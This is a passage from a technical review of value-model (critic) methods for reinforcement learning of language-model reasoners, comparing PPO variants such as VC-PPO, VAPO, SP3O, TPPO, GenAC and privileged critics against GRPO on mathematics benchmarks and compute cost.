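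Their fix is value pretraining. They freeze the policy, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the actual rewards before they start updating the policy. About 100 pretraining steps worked best. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME problems was 30.1% with 100 steps, compared with 20.6% with 50 and 25.1% with 150.

The other fault was in the critic's training labels. The simplest label is the final reward, but common PPO code uses the GAE advantage plus the critic's previous prediction. With λ at 0.95, the final reward's weight in that label shrinks with distance from the end, as it does in the policy's advantages. A thousand tokens from the end, the label consists almost entirely of the critic's earlier predictions. Yuan and colleagues use two values of λ to fix this. The critic's labels use 1, which makes them equal to the final reward, while the policy's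 advantages keep 0.95 to limit noise. They call the full method VC-PPO (value-calibrated PPO).

With responses of up to 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9% in the same set-up. In shorter runs, plain PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. VC-PPO beat GRPO only in mathematics, which made up most of the training data. GRPO was slightly ahead on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the two were level on programming problems.

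A month later Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same company, changed the policy's λ as well. A fixed λ of 0.95 looks about 20 tokens ahead, whether the response has 200 tokens or 20,000. VAPO instead sets

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l},$$

where $l$ is the length of the response and $\alpha$ is a constant, so that the estimate looks ahead by a fixed fraction of the response. With their $\alpha$ of 0.05, that fraction is 5%, and a 10,000-token response gets a λ of 0.998.

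VAPO scored 60% on AIME 2024, which was a record for its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, had reached 50%, and DeepSeek's own GRPO run on that model 47%. Yue and colleagues also removed each of VAPO's seven changes in turn:

| Change removed | AIME 2024 | Concerns the critic or λ? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | |
| Value pretraining | 11% | Yes |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33% | Yes |
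| Length-adaptive λ | 45% | Yes |
| Looser upper clipping limit | 46% | No |
| Equal weight for every token | 53% | No |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54% | No |
| Several responses per prompt | 55% | No |

The three changes to the critic and λ matter most, but they do not account for VAPO's whole lead over DAPO. VAPO took the clipping limit and the token weighting from DAPO, but it also added imitation of correct answers, which DAPO does not use. Without that addition VAPO scores 54%, so in a fairer comparison its lead is about four points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so four points is little more than one problem.

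A simpler method may also avoid both faults. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started the critic from the base language model instead of a reward model and set λ to 1 for both networks. PPO then trained stably on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters without further additions. The larger model beat DeepSeek's GRPO-trained model, which had the same base, on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond in a tenth as many training steps.

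That comparison does not isolate the critic's effect, because the training data differed and the number of steps does not measure compute. Each step in Hu and colleagues' training used 64 responses to each of 128 prompts and updated the critic 12 times. With 64 responses per prompt, a group average would have been an excellent baseline without extra compute. Yue and colleagues judged that the method only matched the best critic-free methods.

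The two teams also disagree about λ for the policy. Hu and colleagues found that λ = 1 worked best. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, λ = 1 gave 29.4% on AIME, while 0.95 gave 41.3% and 0.99 gave 41.9%.

### Predictions that stay flat

A critic can start well and learn from the right labels, yet still fail to separate good steps from bad ones. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this failure value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. The true chance of success jumps up and down during a response, while the critic's prediction hardly moves.

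To measure the true chance of success, they stopped each of 64 responses from a 4-billion-parameter model at 19 evenly spaced points. From each point they sampled 128 to 256 continuations, more than 150,000 in total, and counted how many succeeded. The success rate often changed sharply from one point to the next, but the critic's predicted changes stayed close to zero, and some went in the wrong direction. As training went on, the critic became better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

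Li and colleagues give two reasons. The first follows from the loss function. Suppose the critic's predictions in a response of $T$ tokens are $v_1, \dots, v_T$, their average is $\bar v$, and every position has the same label $R$. Each error splits into two parts, $R - v_t = (R - \bar v) + (\bar v - v_t)$. Squaring this and averaging over all positions in the response, written $\operatorname{avg}_t$, gives

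$$\underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_t\,(R - v_t)^2}_{\text{loss}} = \underbrace{(R - \bar v)^2}_{\text{fit}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{avg}_t\,(\bar v - v_t)^2}_{\text{variation}}.$$

The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right measures how well the average prediction fits the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes any variation, even correct variation.

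In the earlier failed algebra solution, the values before the four steps were 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. An accurate critic has a loss of 0.31 on that response, made up of 0.25 for fit and 0.06 for variation. A critic that predicted 0.5 throughout would have a loss of 0.25.

Over enough responses, the accurate critic still has the lower loss, because predicting the average label at each position minimizes squared error. Suppose another attempt gets the sign right, its value rises to 0.9 before the last step, and it succeeds. The accurate critic then has a loss of 0.11, and the flat one still has 0.25. The penalty therefore explains only why a critic might learn variation slowly from limited data.

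The second reason is that neighboring positions provide largely redundant training data. They differ by one token, so the critic represents them almost identically, and training on their labels changes its weights in almost the same direction. Li and colleagues found that this similarity declined with distance. A 5,000-token response therefore provides far fewer than 5,000 independent training examples.

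They also tested the effect in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. The true value of every square is known, so it doesn't have to be estimated by sampling. As the grid grew, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. However, the training set-up didn't change with the size of the grid, so undertraining could explain part of this result.

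Li and colleagues propose training the critic on fewer positions. Their method, SP3O (sparse PPO), applies the critic's loss only at 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each response, plus 95% if the response has at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's training does not change. To measure variation within responses, they subtracted each response's average before comparing the predictions with the sampled success rates. On this measure, SP3O cut the squared error by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions.

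The policy improved too. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% with SP3O, 37.6% with PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.5%, 48.5% and 47.9%, respectively. Training on up to eight positions worked about as well as training on three, but the benefit mostly disappeared with 16 or 64.

One of the paper's tests fits the explanation badly. Three randomly chosen positions scored 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random positions shrink the variance penalty just as much as fixed ones, and in a long response they usually lie hundreds of tokens apart, so there should be little repetition either. Something about fixed positions seems to matter more than the theory implies, perhaps that they always cover the end of the response. Adding the position at 95% cut the rate of repetitive output from 18.3% to 1.1%.

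It is also unclear why flat predictions should hurt the policy this much, because the experiments use λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline and its errors do not bias the expected gradient. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the errors still add noise to each batch and can change which updates PPO clips when it trains on the same data more than once.

### Tracking changes through log-odds

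*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the same failure a month later. The paper measured how often a PPO critic correctly predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in a response. The critic was right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than guessing. The two papers share several authors, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

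Their fix changes how the critic represents value. With a reward of 1 or 0, value is a probability, and each new token is evidence about the outcome. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{V(h_{t+1})}{1-V(h_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(h_t)}{1-V(h_t)} + \log\frac{P(y_t \mid h_t, R=1)}{P(y_t \mid h_t, R=0)}.$$

The last term compares how likely the token is in responses that succeed with how likely it is in those that fail. In the algebra example, the sign error lowers the value from 0.7 to 0.1. The odds of success fall from 7:3 to 1:9, so the error must be 21 times as likely in failed attempts as in successful ones.

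A standard critic predicts each value separately. TPPO's critic outputs a change in log-odds at each token, adds up the changes so far, and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final rewards as a standard critic.

The table compares SP3O and TPPO on the same seven benchmarks, starting from the same base models:

| Method tested | Model | PPO | GRPO | With repaired critic |
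|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP3O | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6% | 39.3% | 45.6% |
| SP3O | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5% | 47.9% | 50.5% |
| TPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5% | 38.5% | 45.9% |

Both repairs beat PPO and GRPO in every comparison, but the baseline scores differ widely between the two sets of experiments. On the 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO scored 48.5% in the SP3O experiments, higher than the repaired critic in the TPPO experiments. The two teams used different training problems, and this choice, together with other settings, apparently affected the scores more than either repair did.

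The evidence that TPPO works by tracking value better is also weak. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on responses from one fixed policy, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of change in value correctly 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. On changes larger than their sampling error, TPPO's critic was right 53.9% of the time. The difference is real, but a critic that gets 46% of even these larger changes wrong does not reliably identify the faulty step.

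Wang and colleagues report a much larger gain on another measure, the sign of the advantage, which was correct 15 to 20 percentage points more often with TPPO than with PPO. But at λ = 1 the advantage is $R - V$. With a reward of 1 or 0, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage after a success and a negative one after a failure, so the measure cannot detect better tracking within that range. The gap must come from PPO predictions outside the range, or from points where every sampled continuation had the same outcome.

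TPPO's results also conflict with the earlier work. In these runs, VAPO scored 32.0% on the smaller model and 37.6% on the larger one, worse than PPO on one and level with it on the other. This is probably because the PPO baseline already used λ = 1, which keeps the reward from fading, the problem VAPO was designed to fix. Wang and colleagues also do not mention value pretraining, the most important part of the original recipe, when they describe their VAPO baseline.

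### Impossible predictions and inflated advantages

If a critic predicts 1.3 when the maximum reward is 1, a correct answer gets an advantage of −0.3, and the update makes that answer less likely. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, found that ordinary critics do make predictions above the maximum reward, because their last layer can output any number.

To find faults in PPO, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so a sound method should reach a reward of nearly 100%. They then changed one component of PPO at a time.

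The first change did not involve the critic. At λ = 1, PPO's reward rose and then collapsed, and a different clipping rule prevented this. PPO limits the ratio by which a token's probability can change, which allows a token at 0.5 to move much further than one at 0.001. The new rule, DPPO, limits the absolute change instead. But when Qi and colleagues lowered λ to 0.99, so that the policy relied more on the critic, training became unstable again. They kept that setting as a stress test for three changes to the critic and its advantages:

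- **Bounded predictions.** An arctangent function squeezes the critic's output into the range of possible rewards. This stabilized training.
- **Labels from the final reward.** This is the same fix as in VC-PPO, and the test shows why the fault is easy to miss. With labels based partly on its own predictions, the critic seemed to explain nearly all the variation in its labels while the policy's training remained unstable. It was largely predicting itself.
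- **Raw advantages.** Many PPO programs divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. As the policy masters its problems, the advantages should shrink and the updates should fade. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the division makes every advantage a hundred times larger, including those that are only noise.

The resulting recipe, BPCO, also uses VAPO's length-adaptive λ. Qi and colleagues tested a version whose critic also sees the reference answer, an idea that *Le Critique* explores in more depth.

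They then compared BPCO with Dr. GRPO, the GRPO variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. Both methods used DPPO's clipping and the same total number of responses. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 responses per prompt, while BPCO sampled one and so covered 16 times as many prompts. BPCO did better on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 40,300 problems and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. On the base version of the larger model, the two methods did about equally well. On open-ended prompts graded against a rubric, BPCO learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

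This is good evidence that a critic can replace the group. It is weaker evidence about credit assignment within a response, because training with BPCO also covered a much wider variety of problems. Groups of 16 may also not have been the best choice for Dr. GRPO.

The same experiments show that the fixes from 2025 were incomplete. The critic-based baseline used final-reward labels and a length-adaptive λ, yet on Qwen3-30B-A3B it stopped improving after about 100 steps.

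### Gaps in the critic's training data

A critic can also learn the wrong values because of the responses it trains on. Many training programs discard responses that hit the length limit, to avoid penalizing unfinished reasoning. *EasyPPO* (2026) points out that if the critic never trains on them either, it learns the success rate among completed responses only. If 40% of attempts hit the limit and half of the rest succeed, the true value is 0.3, but the critic learns 0.5. The solution is to discard these responses when training the policy but keep them when training the critic.

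*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with value pretraining. Only 5.0% of its 35-billion-parameter model's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct before reinforcement learning, compared with 61.8% late in training. A critic pretrained only on the initial policy's responses therefore has few correct long responses to learn from, and may learn to treat length itself as a sign of failure. When Shen and colleagues instead pretrained the critic on responses from policies of different strengths, it was more accurate early on, and the policy's final average was 80.8% rather than 79.9%. However, that critic also had five times as many responses to learn from, so the variety may not explain all of the improvement.

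They also found that the critic's new output layer, which had just 2,048 parameters, accounted for over 99% of the squared size of the gradient in the first ten updates. A standard limit on gradient size then shrank the updates to the rest of the network too. Raising the limit from 1 to 10 cut the share of affected updates from 99.7% to 12.5% but did not change the critic's final loss.

S3AC beat a modern version of GRPO on average at every size tested, from 1.5 billion to 397 billion parameters. On the largest model, S3AC averaged 87.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 85.1% for GRPO. At 35 billion parameters, S3AC averaged 80.5% over seven benchmarks and GRPO 76.4%, but S3AC also chose its training problems differently in that comparison. With ordinary sampling, S3AC averaged 79.0%.

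A critic can also help choose training problems. It predicts how likely the policy is to solve a problem before the model writes anything, so S3AC can favor problems that the policy should solve about half the time. A group method can estimate a problem's difficulty only after generating a whole group of answers, which are wasted if they all get the same score.

The critic helped most with a single response per prompt. At 35 billion parameters, S3AC reached 80.9%, while the better of two critic-free methods peaked at 70.4% and then declined. On one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models, though, a critic-free method led by 30.4% to 29.8%.

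S3AC trains its critic at every token, which should flatten the critic's predictions if Li and colleagues are right. In two published examples, however, the prediction rises clearly when the model finds the answer. Two examples are too few to rule out flattening, and the paper compares predictions with sampled success rates only at the prompt, not partway through responses.

Newer methods also rely less on bootstrapping. With a length-adaptive λ, the final reward's weight in the first token's credit is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$. VAPO's α of 0.05 makes that weight about two billionths, so the critic determines almost all of the early credit. BPCO's α of 0.4 raises the weight to 8%, and S3AC's α of 1.5 raises it to 51%. SP3O and the main TPPO experiments use λ = 1. The newer critics have improved, but they mostly serve as better baselines, and none of these newer methods provides the early feedback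 Sutskever described.

### The cost of a second network

None of this resolves the original complaint that the critic takes too much memory and compute. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, tried to reduce both by making the critic much smaller than the policy. A 0.6-billion-parameter critic gave useful guidance to an 8-billion-parameter policy, but worked less well than a full-size critic.

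Averaging two small critics did not help at first because both started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they made nearly identical predictions. Liu and colleagues then divided the responses to each prompt between the two critics, which made their errors differ. Training a 14-billion-parameter policy with two critics of 1.7 billion parameters then worked better than training it with one full-size critic, used 20% less peak memory, and took about 20 seconds less per step. However, the method needs several responses per prompt, and avoiding that is one of the main savings a critic can offer.

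Small critics may not suit every task. When Shen and colleagues pretrained critics at 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, the larger one had a lower and steadier loss, although it was also trained on more data.

Most comparisons do not count the resources the critic uses. Qi and colleagues matched the number of responses and acknowledge that this leaves out the critic's memory and computation. S3AC takes 27% to 40% more time per training step than its GRPO baseline, but its results compare the two at equal numbers of steps. A fairer test would give GRPO the extra time, either for more steps or for larger groups. Without that test, the 2.2-point gain on the 397-billion-parameter model shows that a critic can improve training, but not that it is the best use of the hardware.

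The evidence also comes mostly from mathematics and other problems with answers that a program can check. Among the exceptions, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, after training with TPPO and 57.6% after training with PPO, although PPO had made the model worse than it was before training. *EasyPPO* reports stable training on coding and on multi-step web-style search. S3AC has no tests on agents that use tools over many turns, where uniform credit should do the most harm. *T1* trains such an agent with a 122-billion-parameter critic, but it too sets λ to 1.

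## Critics that reason before scoring or see the reference answer

The repairs described so far change how a critic learns but not its task, which is to read a partial answer once and predict the outcome as a number. Two lines of work from 2026 make that task easier. One lets the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a number. The other shows it information that the policy can't see, such as the correct answer.

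### Why one pass may be too little

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that an ordinary critic may be unable to represent some value functions, however large it is. If the policy still has 3,000 tokens to write, it will compute each one from those before it, and a mistake at any point can change everything that follows. The critic has to predict the result in one pass through a fixed number of layers.

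Two classes of problems from complexity theory, P and TC⁰, make the worry precise. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Some of these seem to require working through the steps in order, such as finding the output of a large logic circuit, where each gate needs the results of earlier gates. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, though the circuit may get wider as the input gets longer. Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, but most complexity theorists believe that the hardest problems in P are not.

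In a single pass, a transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC⁰. Shan and colleagues combine this with a construction by Feng and Zhong, who described decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as anything in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no one-pass critic of reasonable size can compute those values for inputs of every length. Writing intermediate text removes this limit because each new token can build on the last. With enough tokens, a transformer can solve any problem in P.

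This is a worst-case result, and the value functions that come up in competition mathematics may be much easier. Feng and Zhong's construction also concerns the value of the best possible policy, whereas a critic has to predict the value of the current one. In the theory, the reasoning can grow with the problem, but Shan and colleagues cap it at 1,024 tokens. Their critic writes about 300 on average, far too few to write out the rest of a long solution.

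### Larger scalar critics were no better

To test whether the limit matters in practice, Shan and colleagues froze one policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems. They repeated each run with 10 random seeds. The test set had 14,190 partial solutions, and they estimated the true value of each from 16 continuations.

The ordinary critics had about the same error at every size, and it varied widely from seed to seed. Critics that reasoned before scoring had lower errors at every size, improved with size, and varied less. Their advantage was larger on unfamiliar problems. Their error was 20% lower than an ordinary critic's on problems like those in training, 39% lower on MATH500, and about 50% lower on AIME 2024 and on the science questions in GPQA. The larger advantage matters during training because the policy's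 answers drift away from the ones the critic first learned from.

The experiment fits the theory, but how often the critics trained could also explain the results. The ordinary critics trained at every token, while the reasoning critics made one prediction per segment of about 120 tokens. Li and colleagues' SP3O experiments found that an ordinary critic became more accurate when it trained at only three or four positions per response. Training at every token might hold back a large critic as much as a small one. Shan and colleagues did not include an ordinary critic trained once per segment, which would help to separate the two explanations.

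### How GenAC's critic works

GenAC (generative actor-critic) cuts each response into segments at periods and line breaks, leaving formulas whole. For each segment, the critic reads the problem and the partial solution, writes its reasoning, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing by 10 gives the value.

The prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent average success rate, for example 0.29. It then has instructions for the critic to judge the problem's difficulty, infer the policy's ability from what it has written, and look for progress, errors or confusion.

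The critic trains in three stages. It first imitates reasoning that GPT-5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, wrote about partial solutions. Reinforcement learning follows, with the policy frozen. If the critic predicts $v$ and the response ends with reward $r$, the critic's own reward is $1-(r-v)^2$, or zero if it gives no readable number. When the true chance of success is $p$, the critic can expect

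$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(r-v)^2\big] = 1 - p(1-p) - (v-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $v = p$. If $p$ is 0.7, a score of 7 earns 0.79 on average and a score of 10 earns 0.70. In the last stage the policy trains as well, using PPO, and the critic keeps learning from the new responses.

GPT-5 was itself a poor value estimator. Given the same prompt, it had a mean squared error of 0.129, or 0.164 without the description of the policy. The 8-billion-parameter critic's error started at 0.299, fell to 0.137 after it learned to imitate GPT-5's reasoning, and fell to 0.051 after reinforcement learning. Without the imitation stage, its error still fell to 0.056, so nearly all the accuracy came from observed outcomes.

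GPT-5 probably did poorly here because it lacked information about how well this particular 8-billion-parameter model solves problems, rather than because it was weak at mathematics. A strong model can recognize that a partial solution is correct so far, but that isn't enough to predict whether the 8-billion-parameter model will complete it correctly. Newer general models may estimate better, but they would start without that information too.

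Shan and colleagues also tested whether each critic could pick the best of several possible next segments, as judged by 32 continuations from each:

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The reasoning critic is clearly better, though with eight candidates it still misses the best one two times out of three.

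### Does the gain repay the cost?

After 200 training steps, the policy trained with GenAC averaged 51.90% on six mathematics benchmarks. VC-PPO, ByteDance's repaired scalar critic, reached 50.39% and GRPO 50.22%. All three methods sampled eight responses per prompt.

GenAC's lead over VC-PPO looks smaller when VC-PPO is run more than once. Three VC-PPO runs averaged 50.85%, and the best reached 51.23%. Three GRPO runs averaged 49.96%. GenAC was run only once. In the original comparison, more than four-fifths of its 1.7-point lead over GRPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 problems.

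The critic generates about 300 tokens for every 120 that the policy generates. Shan and colleagues count arithmetic operations and find that each iteration takes 2.1 times as much compute as an iteration of PPO. A whole run, including the critic's pretraining, takes 4.5 times as much as a GRPO run. The gap in training time may be wider, because generating a token is slower than reading one and their count ignores this difference.

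On this evidence, the gain does not justify the extra compute. With 4.5 times the compute, GRPO could sample about 36 responses per prompt instead of eight, or cover many more problems, but nobody ran that comparison. The best argument for GenAC is that its lead was still growing when training stopped. A version that uses less compute might also change this conclusion. Shan and colleagues calculate that scoring five segments of a long response instead of 33 would reduce the compute per iteration from 3.8 to 2.1 times GRPO's, but they did not train a policy that way.

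GenAC also makes limited use of its critic's accuracy because it sets λ to 1, which reduces the critic to a baseline. In one published example, the predicted value fell from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy wrongly rejected a valid solution. The response failed, so the mistake gets an advantage of −0.6, the same as any correct step in that response that began at a value of 0.6.

Writing text is not enough to make a critic accurate. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a critic that writes comments on the work of customer-service agents. A separate model turned the comments into probabilities of success, which explained 33% of the variance in outcomes on retail tasks and 26% on airline tasks. The predictions of a scalar critic trained on the same attempts explained 41% and 28%. Only the scalar critic was trained to predict outcomes, so the comparison doesn't contradict GenAC, whose critic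 is rewarded for predicting them.

### Which hidden information is allowed

The other approach keeps the scalar critic but gives it information the policy doesn't receive. Researchers call this a privileged critic, and the idea comes from robotics. Pinto and colleagues trained robot policies on camera images alone, with a critic that also received the full state of the simulator. The critic is used only during training, so the finished robot doesn't need the simulator state.

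*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that giving such a critic any signal that depends on the environment's hidden state doesn't bias the policy gradient. The paper adds that the signal doesn't necessarily make the value easier to learn.

Venkatraman and colleagues brought privileged critics to language models in *Le Critique*, as Qi and colleagues did in one version of BPCO. Let $z$ be the hidden information. The critic's prediction $V(h_t, z)$ is a safe baseline if $z$ is independent of the next token $y_t$ once we know the text so far. In that case, the average splits into two factors:

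$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(h_t,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_t,z)\,\big|\,h_t\big]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\,\big|\,h_t\big].$$

The second factor is zero, by the proof given earlier for ordinary baselines.

A reference answer meets this condition because it exists before the model writes anything, so no choice of token can change it. Other responses to the same prompt and their rewards also meet it, because the model samples them separately. Later feedback on the response itself, such as a compiler's error message, does not meet it because it depends on what the model writes. In the extreme case, a critic given the final verdict would predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

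A perfect critic would gain nothing from seeing the reference answer or the other responses. The reference answer follows from the problem, so a perfect critic would already know it. The other responses are independent attempts, so once the policy and the partial response are fixed, they don't change this response's chance of success. For a fixed policy, the extra context therefore only makes the same value easier to work out, although *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes value prediction as partly a problem of missing information. An imperfect critic can compare a partial solution with the reference answer instead of solving the problem, and can use the other responses to judge how well the policy currently performs. GenAC's written reasoning and its prompt about the policy serve much the same purposes.

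By contrast, showing the critic a programming task's hidden tests adds information if the tests check for something the prompt leaves unclear.

### What privileged critics achieved

Venkatraman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on three kinds of task and compared a group average, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic. Their main experiments kept λ at 1.

On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, the privileged critic saw the reference answer and the ordinary critic did not. With eight responses per prompt, both critics did better than the group average, and the privileged critic did slightly better than the ordinary one. With one response per prompt, the ordinary critic matched the privileged one for much of training but leveled off earlier.

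On CodeIO, where the model predicts a program's output or finds an input that would produce a given output, the privileged critic saw the other three responses in the group and their rewards. The ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, and the privileged critic did better than both.

The privileged critic helped most on Sudoku. The model filled in one cell per turn, and the critic saw the completed grid, so it only had to compare digits to judge a move. A critic without the grid has to work out whether the remaining cells still have a consistent solution, which amounts to solving much of the puzzle.

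The two critics had the same hardware and training settings, so the comparison between them is fair. The comparison with the group average is less fair, because the critics needed two extra eight-GPU machines, which doubled the hardware on Reasoning Gym. The scores are also rewards on training tasks, not results on separate benchmarks. The critics had only 20 updates before the policy started to learn, compared with about 100 in the best VC-PPO recipe, so an ordinary critic with more updates beforehand might have needed less help.

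In a side experiment on Reasoning Gym, the team lowered λ from 1 to 0.999888, so that at the maximum length the final reward keeps about 40% of its weight in the first token's credit. Both critics then produced clearly better policies. A small amount of bootstrapping may therefore be useful, and a search that tries only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1 would miss it.

Liang and colleagues tested which hidden information helps most. Their method, πPPO, shows the critic two other responses to the same problem, labeled as correct or incorrect. It uses one of each where it can, and adds the reference answer only if all the other responses failed. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics competitions:

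| What the critic sees besides the response | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (PPO) | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| Reference answer only | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| Two responses without labels | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Two labeled responses with the same outcome | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| Labeled correct and incorrect responses (πPPO) | 50.3% | 51.6% |
| No critic (DAPO) | 46.2% | 49.3% |

Only the labeled contrast beat DAPO, the refined version of GRPO. It also needed fewer samples. On the smaller model, πPPO generated 2.5 billion tokens during training, compared with 4.4 billion for DAPO. However, πPPO's critic has to read two extra responses for every one it scores.

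With a critic of only 0.6 billion parameters, the 4-billion-parameter policy still scored 47.8%, well above PPO with a critic seven times as large.

Liang and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with success rates measured from 256 continuations. Near the end of a response, the squared error was about 0.05 for πPPO's critic and about 0.15 for PPO's. Changes in the success rate from one step to the next were still hard to predict. In the most common kinds of reasoning step, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was about 0.2 for πPPO and nearly zero for PPO, so even πPPO's critic would be an unreliable guide to which step went wrong.

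A better critic does not always produce a better policy. Wei and colleagues gave their critic the reference answer and a worked solution while training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. At the last token, its predictions explained 97% of the variance in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. Yet the policies trained with the two critics differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 points on the average of five benchmarks.

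One reason may be that the improvement comes late in the response. By the last token, a critic with the reference answer only has to compare two answers, but the policy has already made nearly all its decisions. The result also agrees with the second row of the table, where the reference answer alone added only 2.1 and 0.6 points. The large gain in πPPO comes from contrasting attempts, and the evidence for it so far is one team's mathematics experiments, with some support from CodeIO.

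### Mixing the critic with the group average

TETHER, the other method in *Le Critique*, guards against a critic that isn't accurate yet. Its baseline is a weighted average of two predictions:

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\, b_i^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\, V(h_{i,t}).$$

Here $b_i^{\text{LOO}}$ is RLOO's baseline, the average reward of the other responses to the prompt, and $V(h_{i,t})$ is an ordinary critic's prediction. If the other responses average 0.5, the critic predicts 0.2 and $\rho$ is 0.6, the combined baseline is 0.32.

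Training starts with $\rho$ at 0, which is equivalent to plain RLOO. After each batch, TETHER calculates which $\rho$ would have best predicted that batch's rewards and updates a running average of these values. The new $\rho$ applies only to the next batch, because otherwise each response's own reward would affect its baseline and break the independence condition.

TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks Venkatraman and colleagues tried: Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics proofs. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, matched it on CodeIO, and did worse on Sudoku.

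Sudoku is also where $\rho$ rose highest, even though the ordinary critic did worst there when used alone. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic eventually became accurate, but had already done lasting damage early in training. TETHER reduced that damage but did not eliminate it. TETHER is a cautious way to add a critic for a team that already samples groups, but it rules out sampling only one response per prompt.

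### Part critic, part verifier

GenAC's critic is a value function because it is trained to predict whether a particular policy will succeed from the current point. It closely resembles a verifier, though, since it is a separate language model that reads a solution, writes comments on errors and progress, and gives a score.

This kind of critic could also be useful after training, because it needs only the problem, the partial answer and some facts about the policy. A critic that relies on a reference answer can't rank new answers to a question nobody has solved. πPPO has the same problem, since it depends on correctness labels that don't exist at test time. GenAC's remaining drawback is that it needs a second model about as large as the policy. RL^V avoids this by training a single model to solve problems and to judge finished answers.

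## The case for training the reasoner to verify its own answers

*Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) proposes RL^V, which adds a verification task to training without a critic. While a model learns to solve problems, the same weights also learn to answer "Yes" or "No" when a prompt asks whether a finished solution is correct. The Montreal AI institute Mila (2025) lists the paper among its posters at that year's Conference on Language Modeling.

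### The scorer that left with the critic

The argument for RL^V starts from the third use of the critic, scoring answers at test time. Anyone who samples many answers to a question needs a way to choose one. PPO's critic can help because its prediction at the end of a response estimates whether the answer is right, but GRPO doesn't train a critic.

GRPO already produces the data needed to train a verifier. Each training step generates a batch of solutions and labels each one correct or incorrect, but the algorithm discards these labels after one round of updates.

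Sareen and colleagues compare RL^V with two existing options. The first, called LLM-as-a-judge, prompts the trained model to grade its own answers without training it to grade. This needs no extra setup, but several studies reviewed in *FABSVer* (2026) found that models trained only to get answers right tend to accept their own mistakes. The second option is a separate verifier, which needs its own training run and takes up memory alongside the solver. RL^V is meant to provide most of the benefit of a separate verifier with almost as little overhead as LLM-as-a-judge.

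But users of GRPO probably gave up less than the title *Don't throw away your value model!* suggests. In that paper, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observed that most people who trained with PPO discarded the critic anyway. When they used a critic to pick the best of 50 finished texts in a task that required a positive or negative tone, the success rate improved little or not at all. They got much better results by using the critic to guide a search over unfinished text.

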